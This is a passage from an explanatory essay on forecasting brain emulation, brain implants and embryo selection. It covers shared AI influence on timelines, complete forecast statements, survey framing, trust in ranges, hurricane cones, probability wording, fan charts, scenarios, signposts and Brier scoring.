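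Bostrom's argument that several paths give humanity more chances is weaker if the paths share an influence such as AI.

Suppose each path has a 60% chance of succeeding by 2055 if advanced AI comes early and a 10% chance if it does not. If there is a 50% chance of early AI, each path has a 35% chance overall. The table compares the results of treating the paths as independent and of calculating the two AI cases separately, then averaging them.

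| Outcome by 2055 | Treated as independent | With AI as a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one path succeeds | 73% | 60% |
| All three succeed | 4% | 11% |
| None succeeds | 27% | 40% |

Multiplying the three separate forecasts together overstates the chance that at least one path arrives early and understates the chance that all three do. Even the right-hand column assumes that AI progress is the only influence the paths share. A shared shortage of funding or a public backlash against all enhancement would lower the 60% further.

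Brain research could also affect AI, because a partial model of how the brain learns might be useful to AI companies long before anyone completes an emulation. The memo's author thinks the effect is small, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day.

The three timelines would also shift together if early AI delayed all of them, for instance by making enhancement seem pointless. But AI might instead speed up emulation while persuading parents that embryo selection is not worth the trouble. An early date for one would then tend to go with a late date for the other, and treating the two as independent would understate the chance that at least one technology arrives early.

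## How to present a range of outcomes

A forecast that depends on AI, funding and regulation has many conditions, and people who repeat it tend to leave them out. Readers may then see a probability that the forecaster never gave, as has happened with the best-known forecast for brain emulation.

### How a 40% chance became 50%

In the main version of his 2014 model, Sandberg put the chance of emulation before 2064 at 50% "if it ever arrives". In 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote in an appendix that emulation had a probability of approximately 50% by 2064, and credited the estimate to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

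The four missing words matter because counting the runs that never reach emulation lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40%. The shorter version also drops most of the model's other conditions, though Sarma and colleagues kept the caveat that the date depends on which features of the brain an emulation has to reproduce.

The wrong citation makes the mistake harder to find, because the roadmap estimates when computers could handle each level of detail but doesn't contain the model that produced 2064. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their text, and they report that the drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper. Each author then checked every reference but missed this error. It is unclear whether a language model or a person introduced it.

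Sandberg writes that if emulation doesn't arrive this century, there may remain a "tail probability" of about 10% that it arrives later. This could mean 10% of all runs, in which case 70% of runs succeed by 2100, or 10% of the runs that have not succeeded by then, in which case 78% do. A short list of dates and probabilities would have prevented the ambiguity.

### The parts of a sound statement

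Other people may shorten a forecast, so the forecaster can publish a complete version for them to check. The complete version needs seven parts.

| Part | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| An exact milestone | "Brain emulation" could mean a fly, a generic human or a particular person |
| Probabilities for several dates | A median alone could come with a range of 27 years or 165 |
| The never-share | Leaving it out moves the median earlier |
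| The conditions | A forecast that assumes no advanced AI may be useless to someone who expects it soon |
| Results from more than one model | Changing the computing curve moved Sandberg's median by up to 56 years |
| What would change the estimate | Readers can tell which news matters |
| The date of the estimate | Readers can tell which evidence the forecaster could have used |

Here is a complete statement for emulation, using Sandberg's figures:

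In 2014, Anders Sandberg modelled when a project with $1 million to $1 billion for computing could first run a one-to-one model of a scanned human brain at natural speed. He estimated a 20% chance by 2053, 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080, with a 20% chance that computing never becomes cheap enough. These figures assume that researchers can turn a scan into a working model and that somebody funds the attempt, and they don't account for advanced AI. With older computing data, the chance by 2064 falls to about 29%, and the chance that computing never becomes cheap enough rises to 51%. If computing power per dollar grows exponentially without limit, the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2115. Better evidence on how much detail an emulation needs, or a lasting change in the price of computing, would change the estimate.

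Few newspapers would print the full range of outcomes, but they might print one sentence, such as "Sandberg's 2014 model gives brain emulation a 40% chance of arriving by 2064 and a 20% chance of never arriving, if researchers can interpret a brain scan." Because both numbers and the main condition are in the same sentence, someone who quotes it is likely to keep them together. The 40% figure already accounts for the possibility that emulation never arrives, so it is still correct if someone leaves out the 20%. A 50% chance by 2064 would be wrong without the condition "if it ever arrives".

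If the forecast depends heavily on whether advanced AI comes first, the forecaster should give separate dates for the two cases.

### How the wording of a question moves the answer

A forecaster's estimates also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asked some of them for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of occurring. It asked others for the probability that the milestone would occur within a given number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes in framing can move estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years.

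Describing the milestone differently changed the answers much more. The 69-year gap described earlier, between the answers for machines that outperform people at every task and those for the full automation of labour, was even wider in the previous survey.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

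Survey respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the later dates, which is that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. If only feasibility counts, the two milestones are nearly the same, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Respondents may have imagined a list of small tasks for one milestone and a surgeon's whole working day for the other.

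Researchers who survey experts on the alternative paths should ask how likely a technology is to arrive by fixed dates, and also by what date it reaches a fixed chance of having arrived. They should show respondents any conflict between their answers. If they have room for only one question, they should ask for probabilities by fixed dates, because even an expert who thinks the technology will probably never arrive, and so has no median arrival date, can answer it.

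### Whether ranges cost a forecaster trust

Forecasters sometimes publish a single date because they fear that a range will make them look incompetent. Experiments suggest that this fear is mostly unjustified. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the main number, some also saw a range, and others read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

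On a seven-point scale, participants' trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, however, ranges reduced trust slightly, and the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much.

The researchers then gave 1,531 readers of the BBC News website different versions of a real news story on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" next to the rate of 3.9% considered the rate a little less certain, but their trust in the number and in the statisticians did not measurably fall.

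These tests concerned facts about the present. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also tested a forecast, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told some of their 2,309 British participants to expect about 591 deaths a day in the following week, and gave some of that group a range of 371 to 1,081. Others read about deaths in the previous week. Across both periods, average trust in the number was 4.12 without a range, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with a vague statement of uncertainty.

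However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. A forecast for next week is also much easier to believe than one for 2064. Still, the evidence favours giving a range over writing that a date is "highly uncertain".

Readers may not take in how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the unemployment range for some people and doubled it for others, and neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, participants who saw a range did not rate the number as less certain than participants who saw no range did. Ranges may do little harm to trust partly because people pay little attention to them.

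A forecaster should explain the width of a range in words. Most readers will understand Metaculus's range for human brain emulation, 2042 to 2207, better if the forecaster adds, "There is a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2207 or never."

### What people see in a hurricane cone

Readers make other mistakes with pictures of uncertainty. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, by Evans, Broad and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey in which 2,847 Florida residents were shown a hurricane cone. The cone is meant to contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time, but 48% of respondents thought it showed every path the centre could take. On another question, 48% wrongly said that areas outside the cone were safe from predicted damage. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

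The questions were true-or-false, so someone guessing at random would get each one wrong half the time and all four right about 6% of the time. The respondents therefore did hardly better than chance on the two questions above. They were younger and better educated than Floridians in general, but those with more education did not give better answers.

Mistaking the edge of a forecast cone for a limit can be dangerous. Skeptical Science notes that Hurricane Ian stayed close to the right-hand edge of every forecast cone in the four days before it reached land. Anyone just outside the cone who made this mistake would have felt safer than they were.

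Drawing several possible storm tracks instead of a cone removes some errors and introduces others. In experiments by Padilla and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia*, people with no special training saw one of the two displays, with an oil rig marked in the storm's possible path. Those shown the cone tended to read its widening as the storm growing larger and stronger. With separate tracks, people predicted more damage to a rig that lay on a line than to one that did not, according to PreventionWeb.

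A chart of technology dates could mislead in similar ways. Readers might take the end of a shaded band as the latest possible date, or think the years that three scenario lines happen to cross are more likely than the years between them. These experiments used storm maps, so they are only indirect evidence about charts of dates. But they are good reason for forecasters to print the probability outside a band on the chart, and to test the chart on a few people before publication.

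### "Likely" in three official scales

Words such as "likely" are easier to read than numbers, but people disagree widely about what they mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who led the work, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US intelligence agencies and their British counterparts each publish a scale that assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely".

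| Word | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |

The scales use different words for the same probability. The IPCC would call a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 "about as likely as not", an American analyst would call it "unlikely", and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A newspaper that quoted all three would seem to be reporting a disagreement, even though the estimates were identical.

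Publishing a scale that defines probability phrases such as "unlikely" doesn't ensure that people use it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. They generally read the probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the scale. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A forecaster can do the same by writing "unlikely (about 20%)", so that readers don't have to look up the number.

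### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of inflation in 1996. A fan chart looks like a cone of plausibility, but its bands have probabilities. For many years, the Bank drew the fan so that it expected inflation to fall in the darkest band 30% of the time and somewhere within the whole fan 90% of the time.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations and gave the public little information that the Bank could not explain more directly. He wanted the Bank to use alternative scenarios more, to show what would happen if an important assumption were wrong. The Bank promised to act on his review, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker spending and one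 with more persistent inflation.

His criticism applies even more strongly to a fan chart for the alternative paths. The Bank could compare its fans with new inflation figures every few months, but nobody can yet check a fan for human brain emulation. A smooth fan would also hide the reasons for its width, such as the disagreement over how much biological detail an emulation needs.

A forecaster can give probabilities without a fan chart. A table of five dates and their probabilities, with a paragraph on what would lead to arrival by the early dates, would tell readers more than the chart.

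### The case for scenarios without probabilities

Some planners would drop the numbers as well. They argue that nobody knows enough about 2060 to choose between 10% and 30%, and that printing either figure overstates what is known. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, without debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider one unlikely.

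The best-known success of this approach was at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its managers were planning on oil prices staying low and stable, as they had been for decades. Pierre Wack's planning team combined figures on reserves with role-play, in which staff acted as the governments of oil-producing countries. They found that no country had both plenty of oil and a strong reason to pump more of it, as Hughes (2011) recounts in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*. In 1972, the team presented scenarios that helped senior managers imagine a shortage. The following year, Arab producers cut supplies and the price soared.

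Supporters of probabilities can also cite this example. Wack's team told managers that a cut in supply was a virtual certainty unless importing countries sharply reduced their consumption, which is a conditional forecast with a probability close to 100%. Hughes thinks they could be so confident because they studied one industry over a few years, with a small number of governments whose motives they understood. He argues that probabilities are harder to give when a scenario involves many people with unclear motives. Forecasts for the alternative paths clearly involve many such people, so the Shell team's confidence is a poor model for them.

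### The case for putting numbers on scenarios

The main argument for probabilities is that people cannot prepare for everything. Suppose a regulator could spend $2 million now to write rules for healthy implant users. If she waits and such users appear by 2046, writing the rules in a hurry will cost $10 million. Ignoring interest, writing them now is worthwhile if the chance that such users appear by then is above 20%. She can't work out whether the chance is that high from a vivid scenario in which healthy people use implants.

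Supporters of pure scenarios can reasonably reply that the regulator only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 20%, so a published estimate of 23% would add nothing useful. She could also look for cheap measures that help in every scenario, such as a register of everyone who receives an implant, without estimating any probability. Sarma and colleagues add that a decision-maker who knows the chance is 20% still doesn't know how her own actions would change it. That is a good reason to publish conditional forecasts, such as one with the new rules and another without them.

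But if the regulator decides that the chance is above 20%, she has made a probability judgement. If she writes it down, colleagues can challenge it and score it once the outcome is known. If she leaves it out, readers will supply their own probabilities, and some may assume that three scenarios shown side by side are equally likely. The case for giving rough numbers, clearly labelled as rough, is therefore stronger.

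A forecaster can combine the two approaches well by assigning probabilities to broad groups of futures that cover every possibility without overlapping. This invented example concerns brain implants at the end of 2046.

| Group of futures | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| No country lets companies sell implants to healthy adults | 75% |
| At least one does, but no controlled trial has shown that implants raise intelligence | 20% |
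| At least one does, and a controlled trial has shown that they raise intelligence | 5% |

The forecaster can then write a story showing how each row might come about. The probability applies to the whole row, and the story is much less likely because it is only one of many ways the row could happen. She should round to the nearest five percentage points, because she probably can't tell a 20% chance from a 22% chance. Hughes describes more elaborate methods, such as those of the French planner Michel Godet, which use software to combine experts' probabilities for many events and look for combinations that people had missed. The software cannot improve the experts' original guesses.

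### Choosing signposts

A scenario is more useful if the forecaster names signposts, the early-warning indicators that analysts also list when they build a cone. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners should rethink their longer AI timelines if AI systems complete multi-week software projects by themselves or automate more than half of AI research.

A good signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that implants can raise intelligence at all. If they can, she gives a 50% chance that a controlled trial will show it within ten years. If they can't, she gives a 5% chance that luck or poor design will produce a misleading positive result in that time. Her chance of seeing a positive result is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. If she sees one, her estimate that implants can raise intelligence should rise from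 20% to 0.10/0.14, or 71%. If ten years pass without one, it should fall to about 12%.

News that an implant company has raised another $500 million should change her estimate much less, because the company might raise that money just to treat patients. If she thinks there is a 90% chance the company would raise the money when implants can increase intelligence, and an 80% chance when they can't, her estimate rises only from 20% to 22%.

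The signposts below follow from the main uncertainties on each path.

| Path | Signpost | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer interfaces | A regulator allows a long-term implant trial in healthy volunteers | Brings forward the earliest date for enhancement |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implant users solve unfamiliar problems better than similar people using the same AI through a screen | Raises the chance that enhancement is possible |
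| Whole brain emulation | A worm model correctly predicts how neurons respond in animals its builders did not study | Raises the chance that researchers can turn a scan into a working model |
| Whole brain emulation | A team maps a whole mouse brain for under $200 million | Brings forward the date for a human wiring diagram |
| Biological enhancement | A healthy child is born from a laboratory-grown egg | Makes selection among many embryos, and perhaps repeated selection, more likely |
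| Biological enhancement | Selected children score higher than similar unselected children by the predicted amount | Raises confidence in the predicted gains |

Each signpost should have a deadline, because a missed deadline is also evidence. A forecaster who expects a convincing worm model by 2032 should say now how far she will lower her estimates if nobody has built one by then. Otherwise she can keep saying that the model is about to arrive and leave her estimates unchanged.

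### A log of revisions

Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, and some change them a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from 50 years in 2020 to under ten in 2025. A reader who sees only the latest number can't tell how long forecasters have held it.

A forecaster can show why her forecast changed by keeping a log. Each entry needs a date, the old and new probabilities, and the reason for the change. It should also record whether she changed the definition of the milestone. If she decides that a fly emulation must include chemical signalling, her predicted date will move later even though she has no new evidence.

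A forecaster can find a bias in her log long before the final milestone is due. Suppose she puts the chance of human brain emulation by 2060 at 40% in 2027, 35% in 2029 and 30% in 2031. Some decline is normal when nothing happens, because a rare breakthrough would raise the figure by much more than a quiet year lowers it. But her present estimate for a fixed date should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might give later. If she can already tell that she will probably be at 20% by 2035, and sees too little chance of a large rise to balance that, she should lower her estimate now.

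### Scoring the near-term milestones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2064 today, but forecasters can tie it to milestones due within a few years. In this invented example, two forecasters give probabilities in January 2027 for events by the end of 2029. The scores are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Milestone by the end of 2029 | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Score | Optimistic forecaster | Score |
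|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approval to sell a lasting brain implant | No | 30% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Published trial of an implant user speaking at 100 words per minute | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain | No | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain mapped | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Birth from a laboratory-grown human egg | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
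| Average | | | 0.07 | | 0.17 |

Both did better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The optimist did better on the two events that happened, but lost more on the three that didn't. If US approval had come in time, the optimist would have won, with an average of 0.09 against 0.15. Five questions are therefore far too few to rank the two forecasters, and a useful record needs dozens.

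A good record on three-year questions would not prove that either forecaster can judge 2064. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus is well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, but that it is unclear whether this carries over to distant, vaguely defined events. Short-term scoring is better at exposing bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. If the optimist expected a complete mouse map by 2029 as a step towards human emulation in the 2040s, and the map is not finished by then, she should push back her date for human emulation or explain how the project can catch up.
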